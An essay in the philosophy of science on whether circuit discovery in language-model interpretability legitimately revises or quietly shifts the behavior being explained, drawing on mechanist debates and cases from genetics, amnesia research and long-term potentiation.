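# How circuit discovery changes the behavior being explained in neural networks

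## Phenomena, circuits and how a target behavior is specified

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding the internal parts responsible. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behavior, such as adding two numbers. The search starts with a description of the behavior and often ends with a different one. The new mechanists, philosophers of science who study how biologists and neuroscientists discover mechanisms, had already noticed this in those fields. Changing the description can be progress, because researchers have learned what the network really does, but it can also make an explanation look successful by quietly replacing the original behavior with one that is easier to explain.

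Research on how language models recall facts shows how a set of prompts can mix the behavior being studied with others. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a network stores factual knowledge. They took 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, completed correctly, and traced the answers to processing blocks in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. But a correct answer need not come from memory. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the writer's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. They inspected the 1,209 prompts and judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts, and that 365 asked about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized the fact. They then repeated the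 tracing on separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses. The finding about the middle layers held for exact recall, but for shortcuts and guesses the critical processing was in late layers, at the last word of the prompt.

The philosopher Colaço describes the general form of this error in *The Problem of Explaining Shifting Targets*. Someone starts explaining one target, shifts to a manifestly different one, and still treats the result as an explanation of the first. In Colaço's example, laboratory work on curcumin, a chemical in turmeric, may explain some effect on tumors when curcumin reaches the tissue, and people then cite that work to explain why eating turmeric prevents cancer. These targets differ because a trial of injected curcumin would support the claim about curcumin in the tissue but not the claim about eating turmeric. The fact-recall case is milder because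 the original finding survived on the cleaner prompts, although nobody could know that it would until someone had separated the two targets.

### Phenomena and their characterizations

We can tell whether a target has shifted only if we know what a target is. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data from phenomena, and their main example is the melting point of lead. The data are individual thermometer readings, which differ slightly even for the same sample because they depend on the purity of the lead, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer notices that melting has begun. If the causes of this scatter act independently, are roughly equal in size, raise readings as often as they lower them and add up, the mean of the readings is a good estimate of the true value. The report that lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees Celsius describes the phenomenon,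 and no single reading has to match it. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why the thermometer showed a particular figure on a particular try.

For a language model, the scores on one prompt are data, and the phenomenon is the stable, repeatable behavior for which those scores are evidence. The comparison with the thermometer is imperfect, though. Averaging thermometer readings works because their scatter is error, but scores may vary across prompts because the network handles some prompts in one way and some in another. In that case, the average is not a good estimate of either.

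A phenomenon also needs a description, which philosophers call its characterization. In *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena*, Colaço (2020) sets out the account that the new mechanists Carl Craver and Lindley Darden gave in 2013. A characterization lists the features that make up the phenomenon and the conditions under which they occur. Precipitating conditions are sufficient to produce the phenomenon, and inhibiting conditions are those under which it fails or something blocks it. A characterization is accurate to the extent that the listed features occur together and the listed conditions produce or prevent them. It doesn't include how the phenomenon comes about, so someone can know exactly when lead melts without having a theory of why.

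How specifically a phenomenon is described affects what needs explaining. Colaço notes that explaining why lead melts at 327.5°C differs from explaining why metals melt. Part of that specificity lies in an implied contrast with other temperatures, such as the roughly 1085°C at which copper melts.

On the new mechanists' view, mechanisms explain phenomena. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a final one. In their standard example, one neuron releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on a second neuron and so change its electrical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that most of the field now accepts: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists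 of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. On this definition, every mechanism is a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, and relevance to that phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. An engine valve, for example, helps make the engine run and also helps make it noisy, but different facts about the valve matter in each case. A mistake about the phenomenon therefore leads to mistakes about the parts, for instance when researchers treat two phenomena as one (a lumping error) or one as several (a splitting error).

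Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They think the field has separated the study of a network's insides too sharply from the study of its behavior, since the search for a mechanism typically begins by identifying and characterizing something to explain. By studying behavior they mean running experiments that map odd cases and patterns of breakdown, not just recording a benchmark score. This is roughly what Craver and Darden ask for under the heading of conditions.

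### From a behavior to a circuit

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each token position separately. Because information moves only forward through the text, the computation at one token cannot depend on the tokens after it. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

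Researchers represent such a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two nodes when one takes the other's output as input. A circuit is a part of this graph. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way of finding one.

Circuit discovery begins with a name for a behavior, such as "entity binding", the ability to keep track of which thing goes with which. The name refers to an ordinary concept with no formal definition, so researchers specify the behavior by building a task dataset, a set of prompts with their correct answers. For entity binding, a prompt might be "The coin is in box A and the lamp is in box B. Box A contains the", with the answer "coin". Researchers normally keep only tasks that the model performs with reasonable accuracy, since there is little point in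 looking for the mechanism behind something the model does not do.

Next they choose a contrast and a metric. The contrast is a second version of each prompt, called the corrupted or counterfactual prompt, that closely resembles the original but has a different right answer. Here it could ask about box B, making the right answer "lamp". A common metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. For the original prompt, this is the logit of "coin" minus the logit of "lamp".

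Researchers then intervene by ablating a component, which means replacing its output with a neutral or corrupted value to see what changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common form, activation patching, as three runs of the network. In the first, researchers run the original prompt and store every component's output. In the second, they run the corrupted prompt. In the third, they run the original prompt again but overwrite one component's output with its value from the second run. If the logit difference drops, the component carried something the behavior needed, so this tests whether the component is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, they put its original output into the corrupted run and see whether the right answer comes back.

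The replacement value can come from a corrupted prompt, or it can be zero, random noise or the component's average output over many prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that zeros and noise can push the network into states far from any it normally enters. Averages and values from corrupted prompts keep it closer to normal operation. They remove only the information that varies from prompt to prompt, so whatever is constant across the prompts stays in place.

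In early studies, researchers identified the important components by hand, alternating between interventions and guesses about what each component did. Algorithms now do most of this. A typical algorithm scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the dataset and ranks the edges. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, usually at least 0.8, on held-out test prompts.

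Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's score on the task remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Rai and colleagues use this formula:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

The metric m is here the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative. G is the full network, so m(G) is its ordinary score. The empty circuit, ∅, is the network with every component set to its corrupted value, and m(∅) is the baseline. C is the circuit, and m(C) is the score when only the circuit works normally.

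Suppose the full model favors "coin" over "lamp" by 3.5 on average, and the circuit alone favors "coin" by 2.7. In the baseline, where everything is corrupted, the model slightly favors "lamp", at −0.5. The full model is 3.5 − (−0.5) = 4.0 above the baseline and the circuit is 2.7 − (−0.5) = 3.2 above it, so f = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline. The score can go above 1 if the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and below 0 if it does worse than the baseline.

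An f of 0.8 does not mean that the circuit gets 80 percent of the prompts right, or that it contains 80 percent of the mechanism. The number also depends on whether the baseline is included and on the order of averaging and dividing. A version that Miller and colleagues examine leaves out the baseline and divides the circuit's score by the full model's, which here gives 2.7 / 3.5, or about 77 percent. With this version, if the full model scores 1 and 5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 3, averaging first gives 83 percent and dividing first gives 130 percent.

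### How dataset, contrast and metric fix the target

The algorithm takes prompts, contrasts and a metric, and finds the parts of the network that matter to them. Together these inputs are the working characterization of the behavior, and the label "entity binding" has no effect on the result. In Craver and Darden's terms, the prompts stand in for the precipitating conditions and the metric for the feature. The corrupted prompt supplies the "rather than". Inhibiting conditions are mostly missing, because researchers who select tasks the model does well seldom include prompts on which it fails.

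In the box example, changing only the corrupted prompt can greatly change the target behavior, even though the original prompts, the metric and the name of the task stay the same. In the version above, the corrupted prompt asks about box B where the original asks about box A. Every token before that letter is the same in both prompts, so the network's activations up to that point are also the same, and patching them changes nothing. The circuit therefore can't include whatever the network did to tie the coin to box A while reading the first sentence. It can include only the step that looks up the answer once the question arrives. Now suppose the corrupted prompt keeps the question and swaps the objects, so that the lamp is in box A and the coin is in box B. The right answer to the corrupted prompt is still "lamp", but the two prompts now differ from the second word on, so the circuit also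 has to reproduce the tying of objects to boxes.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability techniques, treats the counterfactual input as largely defining the task, so it fixes in advance which counterfactual goes with each prompt.

Miller and colleagues found the clearest demonstration in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The only information the program uses from one of the network's edges is each token's position, which does not vary between inputs. If researchers ablate that edge with values from another input, they restore the same positional information, so the output stays the same and the edge is left out of the circuit. If they ablate it with zeros, they destroy that information, so the edge must be included. Earlier researchers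 had tested three discovery algorithms that used or approximated the first kind of ablation, but had graded them against the circuit that the second kind requires, so the algorithms seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the matching circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

Researchers have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task, because studying the network cannot settle the question. Anyone who picks an ablation method has already made this decision, perhaps without noticing. Miller and colleagues see the same choice in a much-studied task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Replacing activations with zeros includes the components that determine that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages leaves those components out.

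A logit difference compares only two words, so a circuit can match the full model on this metric and still give a different answer. Suppose the full model answers "coin", with a logit 3.5 higher than that of "lamp". A circuit that gives "coin" a logit of 14, "lamp" 10.5 and "spoon" 16 has the same logit difference but answers "spoon". The target behavior under this metric is a preference for "coin" over "lamp". A researcher who wants to explain why the model answers "coin" would do better to count correct answers, and one interested in all the model's predictions would compare the two full distributions. Each is a reasonable target, but a circuit that does well on one may do badly on another.

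### Revising the behavior and revising the mechanism

Sometimes a circuit study changes only the account of the mechanism, not the description of the behavior. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a sequence of tokens appears twice, the second time without its last token, and the model has to supply the missing one. They ran an automated search separately on common and rare tokens and found circuits with visibly different edges. Further tests gave no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. Revising which edges matter would not change the description of the behavior, which is that the model repeats the token that came next the first time.

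The fact-recall case is different because the two characterizations, "the model completes facts from memory" and "the model completes facts from memory or from cues in the name", imply different outputs. Only the second leads one to expect a confident answer about a person who does not exist. Saynova and colleagues made up such people with a name generator and, from GPT-2 XL alone, collected 8,352 pairs of prompt and confident prediction in which a shortcut was the likely source of the prediction. These outputs are a reason to revise the characterization, even without any evidence from inside the network.

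Swapping one contrast for another, as in the boxes example, fits neither description. The model answers "coin" rather than "lamp" both because the question is about box A and because box A contains the coin. Both explanations are true, and neither is a correction of the other. A researcher who switches between them has changed the research question, so a faithfulness score of 0.8 on one is not evidence of success on the other.

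## The view that finding a mechanism should reshape the phenomenon

Some philosophers of science think it is often right to change the question partway through an investigation. On their view, the first description of a phenomenon is provisional because researchers write it before they know how the system works. Learning about the mechanism can show that they drew the phenomenon's boundaries too broadly, too narrowly or in the wrong place, and they should then redraw them. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson (1993) named this process "reconstituting the phenomena" in *Discovering Complexity*, a book about how scientists find mechanisms in complex systems.

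Bechtel and Richardson present discovery as a series of choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a flowchart. Researchers begin with a provisional description of the behavior. They then look for the part of the system where it originates, and try to break it into simpler functions that separate parts could perform. Either step may fail, because there is no such part or because the behavior doesn't break up as expected. Researchers can then revise their account of the parts, but they can also revise their original description of the behavior.

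### From visible traits to enzymes

The main example comes from genetics. In the early twentieth century, geneticists tried to explain visible traits, such as the shape of a pea or the color of a fly's eye, by single genes. A few traits fit this pattern well, but most do not, because many genes act together to produce them. Human height is easy to define and measure, but as Kronfeldner points out in *Reconstituting Phenomena* (2015), it depends on many genes with tiny effects, which also interact with causes such as nutrition. A more careful definition of height would not have helped the geneticists, because height was the wrong trait in which to look for the effects of single genes.

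Biochemistry suggested a better place to look. In people with alkaptonuria, an inherited disease, urine turns black when exposed to air. In the early 1900s the English physician Archibald Garrod proposed that they lack a particular enzyme, a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction. His proposal was well ahead of the chemistry. In his 1958 Nobel lecture, *Genes and Chemical Reactions in Neurospora*, the American geneticist George Beadle recalled that nobody crystallized an enzyme and convincingly showed it to be pure protein until 1926. It took about fifty years to fully verify Garrod's idea. By then biochemists had worked out the six enzyme-driven steps by which the body breaks down the amino acids phenylalanine and tyrosine, and had shown that the liver of someone with alkaptonuria lacks the enzyme for one of those steps. Without that enzyme, homogentisic acid builds up and passes into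 the urine, where it darkens.

Beadle reached much the same conclusion by a separate route. In 1933, Boris Ephrussi came to the California Institute of Technology, where he and Beadle began studying the eye colors of fruit flies. This led to Beadle's work with Edward Tatum on the bread mold *Neurospora*. Beadle and Tatum damaged the mold's genes with X-rays and looked for strains that could no longer make one nutrient, such as vitamin B6, and so grew only on food that contained it. When they crossed such a strain with a normal one, the offspring inherited the defect in the proportions typical of a single gene. This suggested that each gene controls one chemical step through one enzyme.

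In Bechtel and Richardson's view, finding a mechanism changed what geneticists were explaining. Geneticists had used a single gene to explain a visible trait, and now they used it to explain an enzyme. They could keep the term "Mendelian trait", so someone who looked only at the vocabulary might have missed the change. In circuit research, a label such as "entity binding" may likewise stay the same while the prompts and metric used to measure it change.

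The geneticists had set out to explain traits and ended up explaining enzymes. The best reason to call this progress is that the gene explains the enzyme, and the enzyme's place in a chain of reactions helps explain the trait. Kronfeldner describes the enzyme as an organizational part of the trait and as a nearer effect of the gene. This explains why the older approach worked in cases such as alkaptonuria, where the loss of one enzyme is enough to turn the urine black, but failed for traits that depend on dozens of enzymes and so do not follow any one gene.

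Kronfeldner is less inclined to call such moves discoveries about the phenomenon and sees them as a way of simplifying. If everything affects a trait, an explanation that mentions everything is useless, so scientists move to a target with fewer and more specific causes. Her modern example is schizophrenia, which some geneticists divide into features such as eye-movement control and the filtering of sensory signals. These features, called endophenotypes, are supposed to lie closer to the genes than the disorder does. But a geneticist who found a gene for unusual eye movements would still have to show how such features add up to schizophrenia. Biochemists have worked out the corresponding steps for alkaptonuria.

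### Feedback between models and phenomena

The change from traits to enzymes illustrates what Bechtel and Richardson describe as "feedback between phenomena and explanatory models", which can repeat several times. Researchers use a description of the phenomenon to identify the relevant parts of the system, then study those parts and build a model of how they work. The model has implications for the phenomenon that nobody anticipated, for instance that two cases which look alike should respond differently to the same treatment. If these implications hold up, researchers change the description, which makes other parts relevant.

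"One gene, one enzyme" also changed in this way. Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, is a protein but not an enzyme, and different genes specify its two kinds of chain. Biologists therefore changed what they were explaining again, from the enzyme to the single protein chain.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland says that descriptions at different levels "co-evolve", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many mechanists accept this as a matter of history. This raises a worry about circularity, because what belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon. If researchers may also fit the phenomenon to the mechanism, they could seemingly make any explanation succeed. The mechanists reply that a phenomenon has to exist, have effects, and survive the scrutiny that scientists give to anything else they propose, so researchers can be wrong about it. For example, Beadle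 and Tatum might have found that damage to one gene usually knocked out a dozen unrelated nutrients. In that case, single genes would have explained enzymes as poorly as they explained height.

### Lumping and splitting errors

Knowledge of a mechanism can also expose the lumping and splitting errors that Craver and Darden describe. Researchers make a lumping error when they give one description to what two mechanisms produce, and a splitting error when they give two descriptions to what one mechanism produces. They can detect these errors only after they have both a description of the phenomenon and some idea of the mechanism, because they have to compare the number of descriptions with the number of mechanisms.

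In medicine, finding a mechanism has both merged diseases and divided them. Physicians long regarded consumption, which wastes the lungs, and scrofula, which swells the glands of the neck, as different diseases. After Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, they could see that both were usually the same infection in different parts of the body. Diabetes, by contrast, was divided into types with different causes. In type 1, the immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, while in type 2, the body has stopped responding well to insulin. Losing weight can sometimes reverse type 2 but not type 1, and a patient with type 1 will die without insulin, so a doctor can't choose the right treatment from high blood sugar alone.

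Mechanists most often use memory as their example. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a young man with severe epilepsy, long identified in the scientific literature only as H.M. Afterward he could not form lasting memories of new events, but he could learn new skills. In one task he traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult at first for everyone. He made fewer mistakes each day over three days, although each day he did not remember trying the task before.

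Psychologists now distinguish declarative memory, for facts and events, from procedural memory, for skills. On Craver's account, people who spoke only of "memory" had lumped together two capacities with different mechanisms. They would have expected a man who could not remember practicing to gain nothing from practice. A therapist who knows the distinction can see that repetition may still teach an amnesic patient a routine, even if telling the patient about it does no good.

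Much of the evidence from H.M. was behavioral, though. The surgery showed that the hippocampus mattered, but his performance in tracing the star showed that one kind of learning could survive without the other. The case therefore supports dividing memory, but it doesn't settle whether a difference in mechanism alone would have been enough to justify the division. Colaço holds that such a difference would have justified only suspending judgment about the old description.

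### The rule for splitting

In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), Craver states the general principle as "dissociating realizers mandates splitting kinds". In other words, if a category turns out to rest on distinct mechanisms, scientists should divide it. A kind is a category that scientists make generalizations about, such as memory or diabetes, and its realizers are the mechanisms that make something a case of it. Dissociating two realizers means showing that they are distinct, typically by disrupting one while the other goes on working. Craver reports the principle as a common assumption in cognitive neuroscience, and much of his interest is in where it fails.

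The argument for the rule starts from the purpose of categories, which is to let scientists predict and control some cases by studying others. This works if the features of a kind occur together for a reason, such as a shared mechanism. If one mechanism produces all the cases, what researchers learn from some will probably hold for the rest. If there are two mechanisms, the cases may look alike under ordinary conditions but differ when conditions change, and a treatment that acts on one mechanism may not affect the other.

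Describing recall and guessing as one behavior can hide large differences between them, as some invented numbers for the fact-recall example show. Suppose an intervention in a model's middle layers changes 90 percent of the answers the model recalls from memory, but only 10 percent of those it guesses from the sound of a name. The intervention changes 50 percent of answers on a dataset with equal numbers of each, but 26 percent on a dataset where four in five answers are guesses. A researcher who treats both as "completing facts" sees the effect fall by almost half for no apparent reason, and neither figure is a good prediction for any particular prompt. Separating recall from guessing lets the researcher predict both totals from the mix of prompts and identify which answers the intervention will probably not change.

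Taken literally, however, the rule would split far too much, because every mechanism has parts, and one part can often be disabled while another keeps working. Craver compares the memory case with the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's argument that the self is an illusion, and calls the two deceptively similar. Both start from the discovery that something we think of as one thing depends on several separable processes in the brain. Such a discovery doesn't always show that the one thing never existed. Driving to work, for example, is one activity even though it depends on a car's engine and steering, which can fail separately.

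Memory is different, plausibly because each kind can do a complete job alone. H.M. learned to trace the star from start to finish without declarative memory of having practiced. By contrast, a car needs both its engine and its steering for every trip. To justify splitting a task, circuit researchers would need to show that one set of components handles some prompts from beginning to end and that another set handles the rest. It isn't enough to show that ablating one attention head has a different effect from ablating another.

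Neuropsychologists put special weight on double dissociations, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, while another loses B but keeps A. *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (David Plaut, 1995) shows that this pattern can appear in artificial neural networks without separate modules for the two abilities. Damage to Plaut's word-reading models could impair abstract words more than concrete ones or the reverse, although no part of the network was reserved for either. This is a problem for applying the splitting rule to language models, which are also artificial neural networks.

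Researchers also have to decide how different two mechanisms must be to count as two. Any two mechanisms differ in some detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some mechanists see no single correct level of detail for comparing them. Craver himself later concluded that the answer depends partly on what researchers want the category for.

### Philosophers on neural networks

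Several philosophers and interpretability researchers have applied the new mechanism to artificial neural networks, but mostly to study how to find or judge explanations. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that explaining an AI system piecemeal does not show how it works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to uncover how a system is organized. Their subject is discovering mechanisms, not revising the phenomenon. The same is true of Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), which applies decomposition, localization and recomposition (combining the parts into an account of the whole) to networks that recognize images or model language.

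In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations of a model that are causal, refer to real things inside it and could turn out to be false. They also ask how well an explanation fits the model. These criteria apply to the account of the mechanism and leave open whether the researchers described the behavior correctly. Williams and colleagues come closer to the topic, but their argument is about describing the behavior well at the start of the search, rather than revising that description once the mechanism is known.

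The case for letting circuits reshape behaviors rests mainly on an analogy with biology. Circuit researchers have some advantages over biologists. H.M. was one patient with one irreversible injury, whereas a researcher can ablate any component of a network, restore it exactly and try again on thousands of prompts. But mechanists have a reason to expect separable parts in living things, and that reason may not apply to neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that evolution favors systems whose parts have strong internal interactions but interact only weakly with one another, because damage to one part then does not bring down the whole. Training a neural network adjusts all its weights together, and the usual procedure does not directly reward that kind of separation. The splitting rule cannot be applied where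 a network has no distinct mechanisms.

### What the view predicts for circuit research

If the mechanists are right, the first task dataset for a behavior should often be a poor guide to what the network does, and researchers should discover this by looking inside the network. We would expect some revisions to resemble the change from traits to enzymes. Researchers would begin with a broad ability and find that the components they identified perform one step of it, and that this step also contributes to other abilities. They would then explain the step and use it to explain part of the original ability.

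A narrower description can, however, come from the choice of corrupted prompt rather than from the network. If a researcher changed only the letter in the question about the boxes and concluded that "entity binding is really lookup", that conclusion would be a result of the prompt. The mechanists' argument covers only revisions based on facts about the network, so researchers would have to check that the narrower description holds under other reasonable contrasts.

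On this view, finding a mechanism should also lead researchers to split some behaviors and merge others. The fact-recall study by Saynova and colleagues supports a split, since exact recall depended on different layers from shortcuts and guesses. If a model uses the same components to continue a repeated telephone number and a repeated line of code, researchers who have named these tasks separately should consider treating them as one behavior. Before splitting or merging, they need to compare what the components compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different edges for common and rare tokens, but this difference would not have justified splitting the copying task.

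The argument from prediction and control also provides a test of whether a behavior should be split in two. After the split, researchers should be able to predict which new prompts will fail together and which interventions will affect one group of answers but not the other. If the two groups still behave alike on new prompts, and under interventions other than those that suggested the split, this argument gives no reason to keep them separate.

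## The view that only evidence about behavior justifies a new description

The mechanists would split a behavior once they find two mechanisms for it, and could then check whether the split helps with prediction. Colaço wants the check to come first. He agrees that researchers often change a description after finding a mechanism, but denies that the mechanism usually justifies the change. Finding two mechanisms for one phenomenon is a reason to re-examine its description, but usually doesn't justify a new one, because two mechanisms can have the same triggers and outputs.

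### Accepting, rejecting and suspending judgment

When researchers accept a characterization of a phenomenon, they plan their experiments as though the phenomenon occurs as described. If they reject it, they conclude that it is wrong and look for another. Colaço adds a third attitude, suspended judgment, which he takes from the philosopher Jane Friedman. People suspend judgment when they have considered a claim and found that the evidence does not settle it. They still want an answer, so they keep investigating.

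Researchers who don't accept a description of a model's behavior can either reject it or suspend judgment. If they suspend judgment about "the model completes facts from memory", they test that description on more prompts, whereas if they reject it, they look for a better one. Recharacterizing the behavior requires more than rejecting the old description, because researchers also need evidence about what the new one should say.

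Colaço's argument depends on the claim that a characterization contains only features and conditions. Researchers can show that a characterization is wrong by producing the stated conditions and observing different features, or by observing the features under conditions it rules out. Learning that a behavior has two mechanisms is not evidence of either kind. For example, a house might have a mechanical thermostat upstairs and an electronic one downstairs, both of which turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. An owner who discovers this has no reason yet to describe the heating differently, but does have a reason to check what happens when the electronic thermostat's battery runs out. If the heating then fails downstairs, that failure justifies a new description.

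Colaço also argues from the purpose of descriptions. People who want to predict or control a phenomenon need to know what triggers it and what effects it has. If two cases are alike in both respects, giving them separate names doesn't help anyone predict or control them. He grants that researchers may have other aims, and that choosing among aims is partly conventional. But researchers who sort mechanisms by one convention are free to sort phenomena by another.

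Researchers also revise descriptions when they have no mechanism. Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, argues that much of psychology aims to describe its subject rather than explain it. Psychologists long held that people can keep about seven items in mind for a few seconds. In 2000 Nelson Cowan argued for about four, because people group items into chunks. Someone who remembers the letters F-B-I-C-I-A as two familiar abbreviations has stored two chunks rather than six letters. Cowan's critics disputed how to tell when chunking had occurred, which is a question about how to measure memory rather than how the brain produces it. Colaço similarly argues that, in H.M.'s case, psychologists had distinguished declarative from procedural memory before anyone could explain either.

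### How researchers rejected memory transfer

*Rip It Up and Start Again* (Colaço, 2018) uses the case of memory transfer to show that a promising mechanism does not justify keeping a description that fails its behavioral tests. In the early 1960s the psychologist James McConnell trained flatworms to react to light by pairing it with electric shocks, then fed them to untrained worms. These worms learned the reaction faster than worms that had eaten untrained ones, and McConnell concluded that learning could pass from one animal to another. Other laboratories reported similar effects after injecting rats with brain extracts from trained rats. Georges Ungar also proposed a mechanism. He isolated a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, from the brains of rodents trained to avoid the dark, and believed that it carried the memory.

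Critics challenged the behavioral evidence. Some reproduced McConnell's result by feeding worms other worms that had been shocked but not trained, so eating shocked tissue could explain it. Researchers from several laboratories tried 18 times to replicate one of the rat experiments and failed. Ungar never found a procedure that worked consistently in his own laboratory or anyone else's. Louis Irwin, a supporter of the research, later wrote that the effect's unreliability had damaged its credibility more than any confusion about the chemistry.

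The failed repetitions are stronger evidence against memory transfer than the result with shocked worms. That result removes a reason to believe in memory transfer without showing that it never happens, much as learning that a room has red lighting removes a reason to believe that a wall is red. On its own, it seems to justify only suspending judgment. In the failed repetitions, the stated conditions were present and the stated feature did not appear. It became reasonable to reject memory transfer as supporters kept changing their procedures and still could not produce the effect reliably.

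### Long-term potentiation before anyone had a mechanism

Colaço's main case is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse (the junction where one neuron passes signals to another). Neuroscientists study LTP as a possible basis of memory, and the mechanists often use it as an example.

In 1966 Terje Lømo reported an experiment on the hippocampus of anesthetized rabbits. When he sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses to one group of neurons, the neurons receiving that group's signals responded more strongly and quickly for minutes afterward. His report already characterized the phenomenon, with the bursts as the precipitating condition and the stronger, quicker response as the feature.

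Tim Bliss joined Lømo in 1968. In *Pursuing Synaptic Plasticity From Cortex to LTP in the Hippocampus*, Bliss (2024) recalls that they worried the bursts were changing the electrode rather than the synapses, which would make later test pulses deliver more current. They therefore sent the bursts through a second electrode and kept the first for test pulses. Most of their roughly 20 experiments showed potentiation.

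Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin then found that LTP could last for a day or more in awake rabbits with implanted electrodes. This showed that LTP did not depend on anesthesia, so they revised the characterization to say that it occurs under "approximately normal physiological conditions". Both sets of experiments were published in 1973. Nobody had yet tried to explain LTP, so this revision could not have come from knowledge of a mechanism.

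Meanwhile, Bliss and Lømo repeatedly failed to produce LTP in anesthetized rabbits in London, although they used similar animals and the same anesthetic as in Oslo. Bliss now believes that stress was responsible, and that the awake rabbits were less stressed because they were used to handling. If so, stress is an inhibiting condition that the original description left out. This explanation came long afterward, but the failures were already evidence that the list of conditions was incomplete.

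### The early and late phases

In the 1980s researchers found that long-term potentiation (LTP) in the hippocampus depends on the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving neuron that responds to the transmitter glutamate. When this receptor is activated, the neuron adds AMPA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor, at the synapse. If stimulation continues, the neuron also switches on genes and makes new proteins. *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) reports that blocking NMDA receptors after LTP has begun does not end it, and that new proteins help to maintain LTP but are not needed to start it. Researchers came to distinguish between early and late LTP.

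Researchers were cautious about splitting LTP into distinct categories, although the rule that distinct mechanisms require distinct categories seems to call for it. As Colaço recounts, Bliss and Graham Collingridge wrote in 1993 that any division into phases had to be tentative. In 1998 Emily Huang argued for taking the division seriously because the phases needed different stimulation and lasted for different lengths of time, but she still suggested treating LTP as one phenomenon that changes over time.

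In 2018 Bliss and colleagues distinguished two forms, LTP1 and LTP2. They argued that the two should be told apart by the timing of the bursts rather than by duration, because early LTP can last for varying lengths of time. They suggested that the existence of two forms could explain conflicting results about the biochemistry. They used evidence about triggers to correct the account of the mechanism, which is the reverse of what the mechanists' rule leads us to expect.

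Newer experiments separate the phases more directly. In *Dissecting the molecular triggers of early and late long-term potentiation*, Wang, Schweizer and colleagues (2026) used light to switch on CaMKII, an enzyme involved in early LTP, in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. The synapses grew stronger for at least 25 minutes, but were no stronger than controls one or two days later. In other slices, the researchers used light to inhibit the enzyme while making connected neurons fire in close succession, which normally produces both phases. Early LTP did not appear, yet the synapses were stronger three days later.

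The evidence for early LTP without late LTP is weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that strengthening so many synapses at once may have caused the neurons to weaken them all again, which would hide any late LTP. The output also differed in the inhibitor experiment. With the enzyme working, only synapses that had been active during the paired firing were stronger after three days, but with it inhibited, other synapses on the same neurons were strengthened about as much. This comparison used only six to eight cultures per group.

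These results meet Colaço's standard in one respect, because Wang and colleagues measured synaptic strength and found that two features can occur separately. But they separated the features by interfering with the mechanism. Someone developing a drug that blocks CaMKII needs a description that covers this condition, while someone describing what ordinary stimulation does to a healthy synapse may not.

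### Forms that do not depend on the NMDA receptor

Researchers also found potentiation elsewhere in the nervous system, and some of it did not involve the NMDA receptor. In this case many did conclude that LTP was more than one phenomenon. Robert Malenka and Mark Bear wrote in 2004 that LTP was clearly not "unitary", and asked colleagues to specify which synapses they were studying and how they triggered the effect.

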